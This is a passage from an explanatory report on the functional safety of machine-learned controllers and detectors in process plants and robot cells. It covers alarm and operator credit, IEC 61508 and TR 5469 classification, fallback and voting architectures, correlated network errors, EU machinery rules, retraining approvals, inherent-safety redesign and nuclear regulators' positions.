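Defenders of human authority reply that Texas City and the alarm floods show bad working conditions, which owners can change. The evidence is strongest for better alarms. In the experiment by Amazu and colleagues, prioritising the alarms significantly reduced errors during the cooling failure, but the AI adviser did not. Prioritisation made little difference on the easier faults, and the group with unfiltered alarms set the cooling temperature more accurately. Moving the procedures from paper to the screen did little except speed up the response to the simplest fault.

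Displays can also make a false reading easier to catch. After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board recommended that the refinery's screens show a tower's material balance, which compares the amount flowing in with the amount flowing out. An operator who sees three hours of inflow and almost no outflow has a reason to doubt a reading that shows the level falling. For a learned controller, a similar display might show the valve position beside the position that the conventional loop would have set. The operator could use a large gap between the two to decide where to check for an error, though the gap would not prove there was one.

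To keep skills from fading, Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical. Bridges and colleagues calculated that practising a response four times a year instead of once lowers the failure probability from about 0.022 to just under 0.01. That is an estimate from a model, and the 98 drills did not compare operators who practised often with those who practised rarely. Simulator sessions also avoid two problems with practising on the real plant, which runs less efficiently under manual control and may suffer the very upset the exercise was meant to prepare for if the operator is unpractised.

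The case for explicit handover and better staffing is based more on accidents than on measurement. UKOPA (2025), guidance from the British association of pipeline operators, repeats recommendations made after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. These include a standard for communication at shift change, suitable staffing and shift patterns, and control rooms where operators can reliably detect and diagnose incidents. UKOPA gives no figures for how much each measure helps.

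A plant with a learned controller has a second kind of handover, from software to person, and its engineers can design it with the same care. The screen should show the controller's objective, which limits were active and what it last changed. The fallback loop should hold the plant steady while the operator reads this, because an operator who takes over a plant that is still changing has to deal with that before reading an explanation.

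### Which arrangements deserve credit

Under the independence rule, an analyst cannot credit an operator's response to an alarm if that operator helped cause the event by carrying out harmful advice or approving a harmful command. This applies even if the alarm itself is independent. Bridges and colleagues do not let an analyst assume that an operator whose error started an event will then correct it, because whatever caused the error, such as fatigue or a wrong belief about the plant, may still be present. When the learned controller acts alone, the operator has made no error, so the analyst can credit the same response. A plant that wants both operator approval and credit for the alarm response needs a different person to answer the alarm.

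Having operators act on a controller's advice or approve its proposals can make dangerous commands rarer. A plant owner can record how often operators reject a proposal and how often a bad one gets through, and use that record when estimating how often dangerous commands will be carried out. But neither arrangement should be given its own risk reduction factor, because the operator usually judges the proposal from the same readings that misled the controller, and may have stopped reading proposals carefully after seeing so many.

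An override without an alarm should also get no credit in the risk calculation. Its time budget can't be worked out, because an operator might take ten seconds or the rest of the shift to detect the problem. The plant still needs the override so that operators can respond to unforeseen events.

That leaves the operator's response to an independent alarm, which can be credited with reducing risk by a factor of 10 when it meets all the conditions. If it had its own transmitter and its own valve to the flare, it would reduce the risk on the separator tank as much as the second, conventional controller described earlier. The shutdown and the relief valve would have to stay, because a person who fails one time in ten needs a more reliable safeguard behind them. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* holds that an operator's response should never be the last line of defence.

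## The case for giving learned components a rated safety role

Trips, filters and alarms all depend on measurements from conventional instruments, but no such instrument can detect some hazards. A light curtain at the entrance to a robot cell detects anyone who walks through the beam, but it can't tell whether a maintenance worker is still kneeling behind a pallet when a colleague presses restart. A camera may have a clear view of the worker. Nobody has written good rules by hand for finding a kneeling person in an image, but a trained network can do it most of the time. Conventional alarms can also miss equipment faults. In the hours before a compressor seal fails, vibration, temperature and motor current may all shift slightly in a recognisable combination while each reading stays inside its own alarm limit.

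Excluding learned components from the safety system leaves in place the risks they could reduce. Suppose that once every five years someone tries to restart a robot with a person inside the cell, and that a learned camera function, which blocks the restart when it detects a person, would miss them one time in ten. The camera would reduce the rate at which the robot starts up next to somebody from once in five years to once in 50. Rejecting it because nobody can prove that it always works would leave workers at greater risk.

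That argument supports installing the camera, but not yet rating it. A plant can add the camera as an extra without taking credit for it in the risk calculation. The camera needs a rating only if the plant wants to rely on it, for instance to meet a tolerable frequency that the other layers don't meet on their own, or to remove a fence. The dispute is about what evidence a plant would need before it could rely on a learned component in this way.

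### Why the 2010 rules are hard to meet

Advocates of a rated role cite the programmable controllers of the 1980s, which engineers distrusted for much the same reasons until IEC 61508 set rules for them. The precedent is fair, but those rules were designed for software that people write from a specification, and learned software fits them badly in four respects. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which is identical to ISO/IEC TR 5469, covers most of the reasons.

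The rules start from a specification that a tester can check, such as "Close the inlet valve above 70 bar". To specify "Stop the robot if a person is in the cell" in the same way, someone would have to define a person in terms of pixels, which nobody can do. The training images and the loss function (the score that training tries to minimise) replace that definition, so a reviewer can't trace a piece of behaviour to an individual statement.

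The next difficulty is keeping the network free of design faults. In conventional safety software, engineers match each hazard with one or more measures, keep the measures from interfering with each other, and verify them one at a time. They cannot separate a network's responses to different hazards in this way. If the team adds images of kneeling workers to deal with one hazard, the new images may also change how the network handles people in the dark. Wrong labels in the training data are another main source of error, and code review will not find them.

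The rules also call for software that people can understand. A reviewer can follow a conventional program step by step to see why it stopped the robot, but a network's parameters don't correspond to steps in human reasoning. Heat maps, which show the parts of an image or network that contributed most to a decision, can expose some mistakes but don't establish that the network is safe, because an explanation drawn from its middle layers may not hold for its final output.

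Predictability is a subtler problem. A trained network normally gives the same answer to the same image every time, but a slightly different image can get a different answer, so passing a test on one image is weak evidence about similar images. The usual structural tests for conventional software, which try to run every branch of a program at least once, don't help much either, because a network runs more or less the same code for every image.

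This does not apply to every component learned from data. Under TR 5469, existing standards can cover a simple linear formula whose coefficients engineers set by hand. They can also cover some formulas fitted by machine learning, if engineers then analyse and verify the result. A formula with four coefficients that predicts a compressor's temperature from its load may qualify, but a network with ten million coefficients will not.

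The 2010 edition has very little on AI. Its table of software design techniques advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, and the edition gives no method for developing a learned safety function.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI along two axes. The first is the usage level, A to D, described earlier. Levels A and B each divide in two, depending on whether the function can make decisions automatically. The examples below are for the robot cell.

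| Usage level | Where the AI is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, with automatic decisions | A network stops the robot when it detects a person |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automatic decisions | A network reports that the camera lens is dirty |
| B1 | In a development tool, for a function that decides automatically | An AI tool helps write the code that stops the robot |
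| B2 | In a development tool, for a function that doesn't | An AI tool helps write the code for a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A learned planner keeps the robot away from the light curtain, so fewer stops are needed |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A network on an isolated computer counts finished parts |

The second axis is the software technology class, which depends on how far engineers can apply existing safety standards to the technique. In class I they can apply them fully. In class II they can't apply them fully, but they can identify extra requirements and methods that together achieve the necessary risk reduction. In class III no such set of methods is known. A technique's class can therefore change as methods improve.

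The existing standards are enough for class I components at any level and for all three classes at level D. At levels A to C, a class II component must also meet the extra requirements, and TR 5469 offers no route for a class III component. A footnote to the table allows a component to keep learning while it runs only at level D. At levels A to C, it may learn only offline, during development.

The table has no recognised methods for the learned controller on the separator tank, which is at level C, if that controller is a large neural network in class III. This is so even with a separate, conventional safety system as backup. Yet elsewhere TR 5469 recommends dealing with a hard-to-test AI component by moving it out of the safety function, to level C. Neither the table nor the recommendation is binding, so a plant owner can follow the recommendation and give the table less weight. An owner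 whose controller learns continuously in service should still expect an assessor to ask about the footnote.

### Classifying a camera-based stop

Suppose the cell's designers want a camera, a trained network and a relay to cut power to the robot whenever a person is inside. They first determine the usage level, which is A1 because the network's output stops the robot without a human decision. If they instead kept the light curtain and locked gate as the rated protection and used the camera only as an addition, it would be at level C, which includes techniques that clearly reduce risk further but whose failure is not critical to reaching an acceptable level of risk. TR 5469 therefore already provides for leaving the camera unrated.

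Next, the designers have to assign a class to each part. The relay logic, the compiled code and the mathematical libraries are ordinary software that reviewers can check against IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, so they can be class I. The trained network can't be class I, for the four reasons above. It is class II if the designers can name the properties it needs and a credible method for showing each one. Otherwise it is class III, and the project has to stop or move to level C.

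The designers work through three stages, which are collecting the data, training the network and running it. At each stage they start with a desirable property and the questions it raises, then move to methods and finally to acceptance criteria. For verifiability, Egawa and Mariani's example questions are how to assess the network's performance and how to decide when verification is complete. They also list performance measures for the pixel, the image, the sequence and the whole dataset. The choice of measure matters because a network that is right on 99.9 per cent of images may be wrong on every image of one kneeling worker, whose safety depends on its performance over the sequence.

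TR 5469 sets out four questions for the test data, which the designers can answer for the cell:

- Is there data for every dangerous scenario in the hazard study, such as a worker kneeling behind a pallet at restart?
- Does it cover the reasonable variations of each scenario, such as posture, clothing, light and steam?
- Is there enough of it, and is it diverse enough?
- Does the network's answer stay the same when the image changes in ways that a person would consider irrelevant?

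Much of the testing effort depends on how many combinations of conditions the images must cover. Five postures, four kinds of clothing, four light levels, three degrees of concealment and two states of the lens give 480 combinations. Designers can instead test every pair of conditions, which takes at least 20 kinds of image. But pairwise testing may miss an error that appears only when a kneeling worker in dark overalls is half hidden in poor light. TR 5469 suggests overrepresenting rare and very harmful events so that their share of the data reflects the risk.

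If the designers can answer all four questions and defend the answers to an assessor, the result is level A1, class II, with a network frozen before delivery. This result permits the project to go ahead only if it meets additional requirements. It does not assign a SIL, which would require someone to show a failure rate.

### Three patterns for the surrounding design

Under TR 5469, an architecture that tolerates the AI's failures is preferable to one that relies only on improving the AI, whatever the class. Akihisa Morikawa and Yutaka Matsubara proposed something similar in 2020, in *Safety Design Concepts for Statistical Machine Learning Components Toward Accordance with Functional Safety Standards*, when most functional safety standards did not recommend machine learning in safety-critical systems. The paper organised the options into five technical concepts and compared their cost and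 difficulty. It was a proposal for discussion and had no operating record to support it. The architectural half of the idea now appears in an official document, as the three patterns in TR 5469.

In the first pattern, a monitor watches the learned component and switches to a simpler back-up without AI. For the camera, the back-up can be the stop, with the monitor cutting the power if the image looks unlike anything in the training data. The monitor is the weak point. Simple limits on brightness or contrast are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data when an image has a million pixels. The network's confidence is also a poor guide, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. A second learned component can act as the monitor, but then the designers have to justify treating it as independent of the first.

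The second pattern is a supervisor that keeps the AI's output within safe limits, also called a safety filter. It suits a learned component that sends commands but does much less for a detector, because the detector's output is only "person" or "no person" and both are valid. A supervisor could limit the robot's speed whatever the camera reports, which would make a missed detection less harmful but no less likely. TR 5469 also notes that if the limits are too simple and tight, the AI ends up imitating the limiter and adds no benefit.

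The third pattern combines several learned components by voting. The November 2022 draft that Egawa and Mariani presented reserved it for cases where neither a back-up nor safe limits exist. The published text allows any of the three patterns to be used alone or combined with the others. Voting alone can therefore be enough even where a back-up or safe limits exist, so it matters more whether the voters fail independently.

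### Do diverse networks fail independently?

TR 5469 describes a method in which engineers train several models independently so that they are "unlikely to produce erroneous results for the same test cases". Suppose that three networks each miss 1 per cent of people and that their errors are independent. If the robot stops when at least two networks detect someone, the system misses about 3 people in 10,000. If any one network can stop the robot, the system misses one person in a million but makes more false stops.

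Now suppose that a fifth of each network's misses come from conditions that defeat all three, such as a worker under a tarpaulin. Those conditions alone cause all three networks to miss 0.2 per cent of people. The two-out-of-three system then misses about 22 people in 10,000, seven times as many as before. The any-one-of-three system misses 20 in 10,000, which is 2,000 times as many. Adding more networks of the same kind would hardly help, because the shared conditions cause almost all the remaining misses.

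The classic measurement of whether separately written programs fail independently comes from conventional software. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program was run on the same million test cases. The programs were individually reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 of the cases, and eight failed together on two cases. That was far more than would be expected if the programs failed independently. The students had worked separately but still found the same parts of the problem hard, and the result has cast doubt on the idea of writing several versions ever since.

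Neural networks also seem prone to making the same errors as one another. Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann compared image classifiers in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) by checking whether they made errors on the same images. Convolutional networks, then the standard kind for images, were remarkably consistent with one another whatever their architecture, but their errors coincided with people's only slightly more than chance. For language models, Kim and colleagues reported in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Some of those matches would occur by chance on multiple-choice questions, but a vote between such models would still often be unanimous and wrong.

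None of these experiments used a safety function in a plant, so their rates can't be used directly in a calculation for the robot cell. But they do mean that anyone who multiplies the failure probabilities of two networks should have to justify treating the failures as independent. According to TR 5469, adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network, generally also work on networks with other architectures, and combining diverse models doesn't always protect against them. Since "what is not in the data cannot be learned," as TR 5469 puts it, testing one model against another is also of little use for finding missing scenarios if both learned from the same data.

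Designers can reduce the overlap by using the measures listed in TR 5469, which include different teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware, problem formulations and sensors. For the cell, a different sensor is probably worth more than the rest of the list. Three networks that share one camera all fail to detect the worker when steam covers the lens, but a radar would still work. A radar with a conventional threshold would also avoid the shared training data. When a safety argument relies on several networks, TR 5469 calls for verification and simulation to demonstrate that they have no common-cause failures. This is hard to do because designers can simulate only the conditions they have thought of.

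### Where the standards stand

The third edition of IEC 61508 will be the first to give learned software a defined place. A 2025 draft of part 4 adds definitions of the technology classes, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025). The draft of part 1, which the British standards body BSI published for comment as *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, applies to class I software. It also applies to class II software in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a new technical specification on AI and functional safety.

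The status of class III software is less clear. The scope of draft part 1 excludes it, but a note allows a SIL to apply to hardware that runs software of any class. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 2 computer running a class III network, even though the network itself had no rating. The draft of part 3, on software, which BSI published in the same way, names classes II and III together in a sentence that breaks off before stating what applies to them, so it would be unwise to read it as permission.

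IEC still listed the edition as in development after the November vote on the final drafts, including parts 1 and 3. The 61508 Association expects it in early 2027. IEC's summary of the final part 1 mentions a clarification on AI and references to outside guidance, but not the treatment of class III. The new edition is therefore unlikely to explain how to build a learned safety function. For class II, that guidance is left to TS 22440.

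This specification has three parts. Part 1 will contain requirements on properties, processes, methods and architectures, to be used alongside the existing functional safety standards. ISO and IEC registered part 1 and part 2, the guidance, as projects in May 2024. The project entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* shows that part 3, the examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. If IEC 61508 comes out before the specification is complete, it will refer designers of class II components to a document they can't yet fully use. They can still agree on methods with an assessor, using TR 5469 as a guide, but two assessors may well ask for different things.

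### Machinery law in the European Union

The EU Machinery Regulation of 2023 applies from January 2027 and covers machines such as robots and presses, so it matters for the robot cell but not for a plain separator tank. Makers of most machinery may assess conformity on their own, but makers of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions must involve an independent body. The same requirement applies to machines with such systems built in, but only for the built-in system.

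The Regulation also has technical requirements for self-evolving control systems. The system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for a year.

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", and engineers can reasonably disagree about whether the term covers a network that was trained in a laboratory and frozen before delivery. A cautious manufacturer of the camera function would assume that the rule applies and go to an independent body. For a component that does evolve in service, TR 5469 has no route at levels A to C.

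The 2024 text of the AI Act classed an AI system as high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that EU law already required an outside body to assess, and the products listed included machinery. The camera function could therefore have come under both laws from August 2027, including the AI Act's oversight duties in Article 14. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for AI in such products to August 2028 at the latest. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and changed how it treats machinery, so manufacturers can no longer rely on the 2024 classification and dates.

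### What retraining does to an approval

An approval covers only the version the assessor examined. Suppose the plant issues new orange overalls and the camera system begins to miss people wearing them. The engineers add 5,000 images of orange overalls and retrain the network. In conventional software, they would change a few lines, work out which functions those lines affect, and retest those functions. Retraining may change every parameter, and the new network may fail to detect a kneeling worker whom the old one detected. The engineers therefore have to repeat the tests for every scenario, including those unrelated to overalls.

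IEC 61508 already treats changes to safety software as a controlled activity. According to IEC's summary, the final draft of part 3 adds requirements on regression testing, which checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. TR 5469 recommends planning the update procedure from the start of design. Under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer with a type-examination certificate must tell the independent body about changes that may affect conformity and get additional approval for them. If a plant owner retrains the network without the manufacturer, the change can count as a substantial modification if it is unplanned, creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and calls for new protective measures. The owner then takes on the manufacturer's legal duties.

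A sensible procedure would keep the approved network in control of the relay while the new one runs on the same images, with no connection to the relay. The engineers could examine every case where their outputs differ, run the full set of tests, and only then apply for approval. They would also keep the old version so they could go back to it.

All this takes weeks or months, so a rated network will probably be updated rarely, perhaps once a year. Between updates, new overalls, ageing lenses and rearranged pallets can make its inputs drift away from its training data. More frequent retraining would limit this drift but make approval harder to maintain. The unrated controller on the tank avoids this problem because the approval there covers the shutdown function.

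## The case for redesigning the plant or the task

The architectures described so far leave the hazard in place and add something to control it, such as a trip, a filter, an alarm or a rated camera. Each addition reduces the risk by a limited factor, and some hazards need a larger reduction than all of them combined can credibly provide. In those cases, supporters of redesign would reduce the hazard itself or limit the learned controller to a smaller task in which its worst command does little harm.

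### Inherent safety

In process engineering the idea goes back to Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. The plant oxidised cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, but only about 6 per cent of it reacted on each pass, so a large quantity circulated hot and under pressure. Kletz asked why the plant needed to contain so much cyclohexane. He titled his 1978 article on the subject "What you don't have, can't leak".

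Engineers now usually summarise Kletz's approach, inherent safety, in four verbs. They minimise the amount of dangerous material, substitute a safer one, moderate the pressure and temperature, and simplify the equipment so that it can go wrong in fewer ways. The designers of the separator tank cannot substitute a safer material because the flammable gas is the product, but they can still consider a smaller tank, a lower pressure or fewer valves that can trap the gas.

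Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the 1986 study of separately written programs, reached a similar position through her work on software. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) she argues that safety is a property of the whole system, and that an accident can happen while every component does what its designers specified. One of her examples, which Kletz had described earlier, is a computer-controlled reactor in England. The programmers had been told that on any fault the computer should leave all the valves as they were and sound an alarm. The computer received a signal of low oil in a gearbox just after it had added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water. It held the water at the low flow, the reactor overheated, and the relief valve discharged the contents into the air.

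A more reliable computer would have done the same, so Leveson's argument also applies to a learned controller that gets a perfect score on its training objective. Designers have to ask which commands the plant allows the controller to give, and what state the plant might be in at the time.

### A decision procedure

An owner can turn this into four steps:

1. Find the worst command the learned controller could give, in the worst state of the plant, and estimate how often it might happen.
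2. Divide that frequency by the tolerable frequency of the accident. The result is the required risk reduction.
3. Divide the required reduction by the reduction that the independent layers demonstrably give.
4. If the result is more than 1, change the plant or the task and start again.

Leveson's method of hazard analysis helps find the worst command by dividing unsafe actions into four kinds: giving a harmful command, omitting a necessary one, giving a command at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and stopping a command too soon or continuing it too long. For the tank's gas valve, examples include shutting it, leaving it alone during a surge, opening it late and holding it shut too long. The worst case is a fully closed valve at peak inflow.

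Now suppose that the learned controller wrongly shuts the valve ten times a year, and that the tank stands next to an occupied building, so the owner tolerates at most one overpressure in a million years. The owner cannot claim a lower failure rate for the controller, because nobody has evidence for one.

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Wrong closures of the gas valve | 10 per year |
| Tolerable frequency of overpressure | 0.000001 per year |
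| Required risk reduction | 10,000,000 |
| High-pressure shutdown at SIL 3 | 1,000 |
| Relief valve | 10 |
| Reduction available | 10,000 |
| Missing factor | 1,000 |

At ten demands a year, the hourly scale gives a better estimate than this multiplication. A shutdown at the weaker end of SIL 3 fails dangerously once in 10 million hours, or about 0.00088 times a year. If the relief valve then fails one time in ten, overpressure occurs about once in 11,000 years. That is still nearly 90 times too often, and meeting the target by improving only the shutdown would require a SIL 4 function.

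### The rule for reductions above 10,000

IEC 61511-1 (IEC, 2016) requires an owner to reconsider the design if the instrumented safety systems, together with any credited control-system layer, would have to reduce the risk by a factor of more than 10,000 or have no more than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Any SIL 4 function crosses these thresholds. The tank does too, because the mechanical relief valve reduces the risk only by a factor of 10, leaving a factor of one million for the instruments.

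The review has to consider four possibilities:

- changing the process, vessels or pipework to remove or reduce the hazard at its source
- adding protection that does not rely on instruments
- making the consequences less severe, for instance by keeping less hazardous material
- making the initiating event less likely

Taking the gas valve away from the learned controller would come under the last of these.

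The rule requires a review but does not prohibit SIL 4. *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017), a paper by the consultancy Primatech, notes that the second edition dropped the additional requirements for SIL 4 functions. Primatech attributes this to a prevailing view that process plants should avoid such functions because they are too hard to achieve and maintain. The second edition also slightly weakened the standard's support for redesign. The first edition said that an inherently safe process is the best route to safety in most situations, and the second adds that this is sometimes impossible or impractical.

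If the high requirement remains after the review, IEC directs the owner to consider several layers, each credited with less risk reduction, and to confirm the result with a quantitative assessment that covers common causes of failure. That assessment can be hard to pass. Suppose the tank gets a second SIL 3 shutdown, also credited with a risk reduction factor of 1,000. Two independent shutdowns would give a factor of one million. If 5 per cent of the first one's failures also disable the second, the pair gives only about 20,000. With the relief valve, the total is 200,000, which is 50 times too small.

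IEC warns that testing different layers at the same time lowers their combined risk reduction, because the layers are then all at their least reliable just before a test. If two devices have the same rate λ of hidden failures and are tested together at interval τ, the average probability that both have failed is (λτ)²/3. Multiplying their separate averages gives (λτ)²/4, which is a quarter too low.

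### A vessel that withstands the supply

The tank runs at 60 bar. Suppose that its vessel can withstand 80 bar and that the wells and compressors upstream can deliver at most 110 bar. With a new vessel rated for 120 bar, the learned controller could not burst the tank by shutting the gas valve, because the pressure would rise only to 110 bar before gas stopped flowing in. The risk analysis would no longer have to rely on the shutdown or the relief valve to prevent this rupture, however often somebody retrained the controller.

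The main cost is steel. The wall thickness a cylindrical vessel needs is roughly pressure × radius / allowable stress. With a radius of 1 metre and an allowable stress of 140 megapascals, 80 bar requires about 57 millimetres and 120 bar about 86. Pipes, flanges and instruments exposed to the same pressure also need the higher rating. On an offshore platform, the extra weight may require a stronger structure.

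A stronger vessel doesn't remove every cause of rupture. A fire can raise the pressure inside above the supply pressure or weaken the steel, so the vessel still needs its relief valve. Corrosion can thin the wall, and a vessel holding gas at 110 bar releases more energy if it fails than one at a lower pressure. The owner also has to repeat the procedure for the other commands, because a stronger vessel gives no protection when the controller opens the liquid valve too far.

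### Other ways to shrink the hazard or the job

Engineers have used less expensive changes in many industries, mostly for reasons that had nothing to do with learned controllers.

| Change | Industrial example | Cost or new hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller inventory | Nitroglycerine makers replaced batches of about a tonne with a continuous reactor holding about a kilogram | Errors take effect faster, and a brief interruption in supply stops production |
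| Mechanical stop on a valve | Furnace builders fit stops to chimney dampers so that they cannot close completely | The plant loses control range, and a technician may remove the stop |
| Slower dynamics | Hydroelectric stations limit how fast a turbine's gates can close, which prevents a pressure surge in the pipe | A turbine that loses its electrical load overspeeds for longer |
| Narrower operating region | Chemical plants heat unstable mixtures with steam or water too cool to start a runaway reaction | Heating takes longer and output may fall |
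| Learning offline to tune a fixed controller | Commercial auto-tuners measure a loop's response, calculate its settings and then leave them fixed | The settings go out of date as the plant changes |
| No learned controller | Hinkley Point C, a nuclear station under construction in England, has a backup protection system without computers | The plant gives up the efficiency that learning might have brought |

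A mechanical stop that prevents the outlet valve from closing too far looks like the cheapest remedy for the tank. Gas flow through the valve is roughly proportional to its opening times the pressure. If the valve is normally half open at 60 bar, an opening of 37.5 per cent passes the same flow at 80 bar, the limit of the existing vessel. A steel stop that held the valve open slightly wider than that would keep the pressure below 80 bar whatever the controller commanded, provided that the inflow did not increase. But at 60 bar the valve would always pass at least 75 per cent of the normal flow, so the plant could no longer hold its pressure when production was low. Software clamps are more flexible, but they depend on the control system working.

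Reducing a plant's inventory conflicts with slowing its dynamics. When the gas valve shuts, the existing tank takes 100 seconds to rise from 60 to 80 bar at 0.2 bar a second. A tank with twice the gas volume would take 200 seconds, which would give the shutdown and the operator more time but put twice as much gas next to the building. By contrast, material spends about two minutes in the continuous nitroglycerine reactor instead of two hours, which leaves little time to correct an error, but an explosion involves far less nitroglycerine.

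The 1976 accident at Seveso, Italy, shows the value of a physical limit on temperature. The steam that heated the reactor was normally at about 190°C, but it reached about 300°C when the plant's turbine was running at low load. According to the usual explanation, the overheated wall started a runaway reaction in a mixture that workers had left standing for the weekend, and the reactor released dioxin over the surrounding towns. Steam that could never exceed a safe temperature would have removed that cause. It would also limit how hot a learned controller could make the wall by opening the steam valve too far.

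Going back to a conventional controller only partly solves the tank's problem. At one wrong closure in 11 years, the lowest rate an analyst may assume, the required reduction falls from 10 million to about 88,000. The existing layers give 10,000, so a factor of about 9 is still missing, but the instruments' share falls to about 8,800, which is below the threshold for the compulsory review. An operator's response to an independent alarm, worth a factor of 10, would be just enough to close the gap.

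The same figures apply if engineers use learning offline to recommend settings for a fixed controller. A conventional pressure loop has two or three settings, which an engineer can check before installation. The plant gets part of the benefit of learning, but such a loop cannot coordinate pressure and level as a learned policy might.

### When stopping is not safe

The procedure becomes harder when the plant has no simple safe state. A nuclear reactor still produces about 6 or 7 per cent of its full heat immediately after shutdown, or roughly 200 megawatts for a large unit. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then disabled most of the power for cooling, and three cores melted. In such a plant, a learned controller that can still affect the cooling can do harm even after a successful shutdown.

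Designers can sometimes give the process a safe state it lacked. Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor uses gravity, natural circulation and evaporation to remove heat for 72 hours without pumps or operators. A chemical plant can feed one ingredient in slowly instead of loading them all at the start. If each portion reacts as it arrives, closing the feed valve soon stops the reaction.

The slow feed introduces a hazard. If the reactor is too cold, the ingredient accumulates without reacting. The temperature looks safe, but when the mixture warms up, the accumulated ingredient reacts all at once. A controller trained to avoid high temperatures could cause this by cooling the reactor too much. The design therefore also needs a low-temperature interlock that stops the feed.

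If a function must keep running, the owner can at least keep the learned controller from affecting it. A conventional controller with its own power supply can run the cooling pump or hold the reactor's temperature. Because this controller must work continuously, its reliability target is set as a failure rate per hour.

### A robot that falls when the power goes off

Humanoid robots pose the same difficulty in factories. Most machines become harmless soon after a safety system cuts their power, but a walking robot falls over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui et al., August 2026) examines how far existing safety methods can deal with this.

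The Siemens team put a Unitree G1 robot in a partly enclosed 3 by 1.5 metre cell, where it moved a one-inch cube between two stations. A light curtain guarded the open side. When someone crossed the curtain or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent a wireless command and the robot had to come to a balanced standstill.

Engineers can calculate a failure rate for the curtain and the safety controller, but not for the robot's response. In a conventional Siemens design that Ding and colleagues use for comparison, two contactors, or heavy-duty switches, cut the power. Together they fail dangerously about once in 690 million hours. Instead of those switches, the humanoid relies on a wireless receiver on a computer without a safety rating and on its own balancing software. Nobody has established a failure rate for that software, and no humanoid-specific standard covers it.

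Stopping too abruptly can make the robot fall, but a gentler stop isn't always safer, because the robot keeps moving for longer. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step before stopping. Ding and colleagues measured stopping times of 0.3 to 1.0 seconds and put the worst total response time at about 1.1 seconds. At the standard walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, a person covers nearly 1.8 metres in that time, which is more than the shorter side of the cell. The robot may also be walking towards the person.

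Ding and colleagues interrupted communication in four ways, three times each. The robot reached a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials and never fell. Twelve successes are still compatible with a failure rate of about one in five, and the trials tested only lost communication. The researchers do not claim certification for the whole system and leave the full stopping-distance and reliability tests to later work. Until then, they suggest limiting the walking speed and providing physical protection against falls.

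Redesign is simpler for this task. A fixed arm could move a cube between two stations, and it can have brakes that hold it in position when the power goes off. A humanoid is easier to justify for tasks that need legs, such as climbing stairs in an existing building, but the owner should then keep people out of the area where it could fall.

### The nuclear regulators' position

Nuclear regulators work to some of the strictest risk targets in industry. In 2024, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It imposes no requirements but gives considerable support to redesign. It recommends the simplest suitable technology and accepts that AI may be the wrong choice. The regulators consider AI "very challenging to justify"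 where failure would have very serious consequences.

The regulators' reasoning resembles the decision procedure. They know of no method for quantifying the failure probability of an AI component, so the surrounding architecture may have to provide the reliability. Conventional systems can limit the AI's outputs, and if every output within the limits is safe, an unexpected AI failure does no harm. The regulators also warn about indirect effects, giving the example of an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine then trips more often, and each trip can shut down the reactor, which places more demands on the reactor's protection system.

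CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC distinguish between uses of AI. Workers handle some radioactive materials through gloves fixed into a sealed box. An AI-controlled machine doing this work instead might damage the box, but the regulators suggest that this risk may be negligible compared with the reduction in the workers' radiation dose.

The regulators have since said more about their rules than about particular controllers. The NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides in October 2024 and found them generally sufficient for AI, though some points needed clarifying. Its later work with France and Germany concerns software that analyses text such as event reports, rather than software that controls plants.

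*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the consultancy Adelard for Britain's ONR, concludes that an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software. It adds that using AI in a plant may still be justified if the risks are tolerable and the component removes more risk than it introduces. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports that research has found no suitable way to assure AI where its failure has significant consequences. But it also describes signs that a suitable architecture may make some applications adequately safe.

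In May, ONR (2026) announced that Britain's regulatory framework, which sets goals and leaves the methods to operators, was well suited to AI. The project behind the announcement examined two uses of computer vision and did not produce a formal regulatory position, so it gives little support to a proposal for a learned controller on a reactor. ONR plans to review progress in about a year.

### Is redesign worth its price?

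Plant owners have good reasons to object to redesign. Replacing a vessel can stop production for weeks, and the cutting, lifting and welding endanger workers. Oil companies often install very reliable instrumented shutdowns to avoid paying for pipelines that can withstand the full pressure of a well. Redesign may also reduce safety if the owner bans a learned controller because of the worst command it could issue. A controller that handles surges smoothly can reduce trips and restarts, and one that replaces workers in a hazardous area protects them from its dangers.

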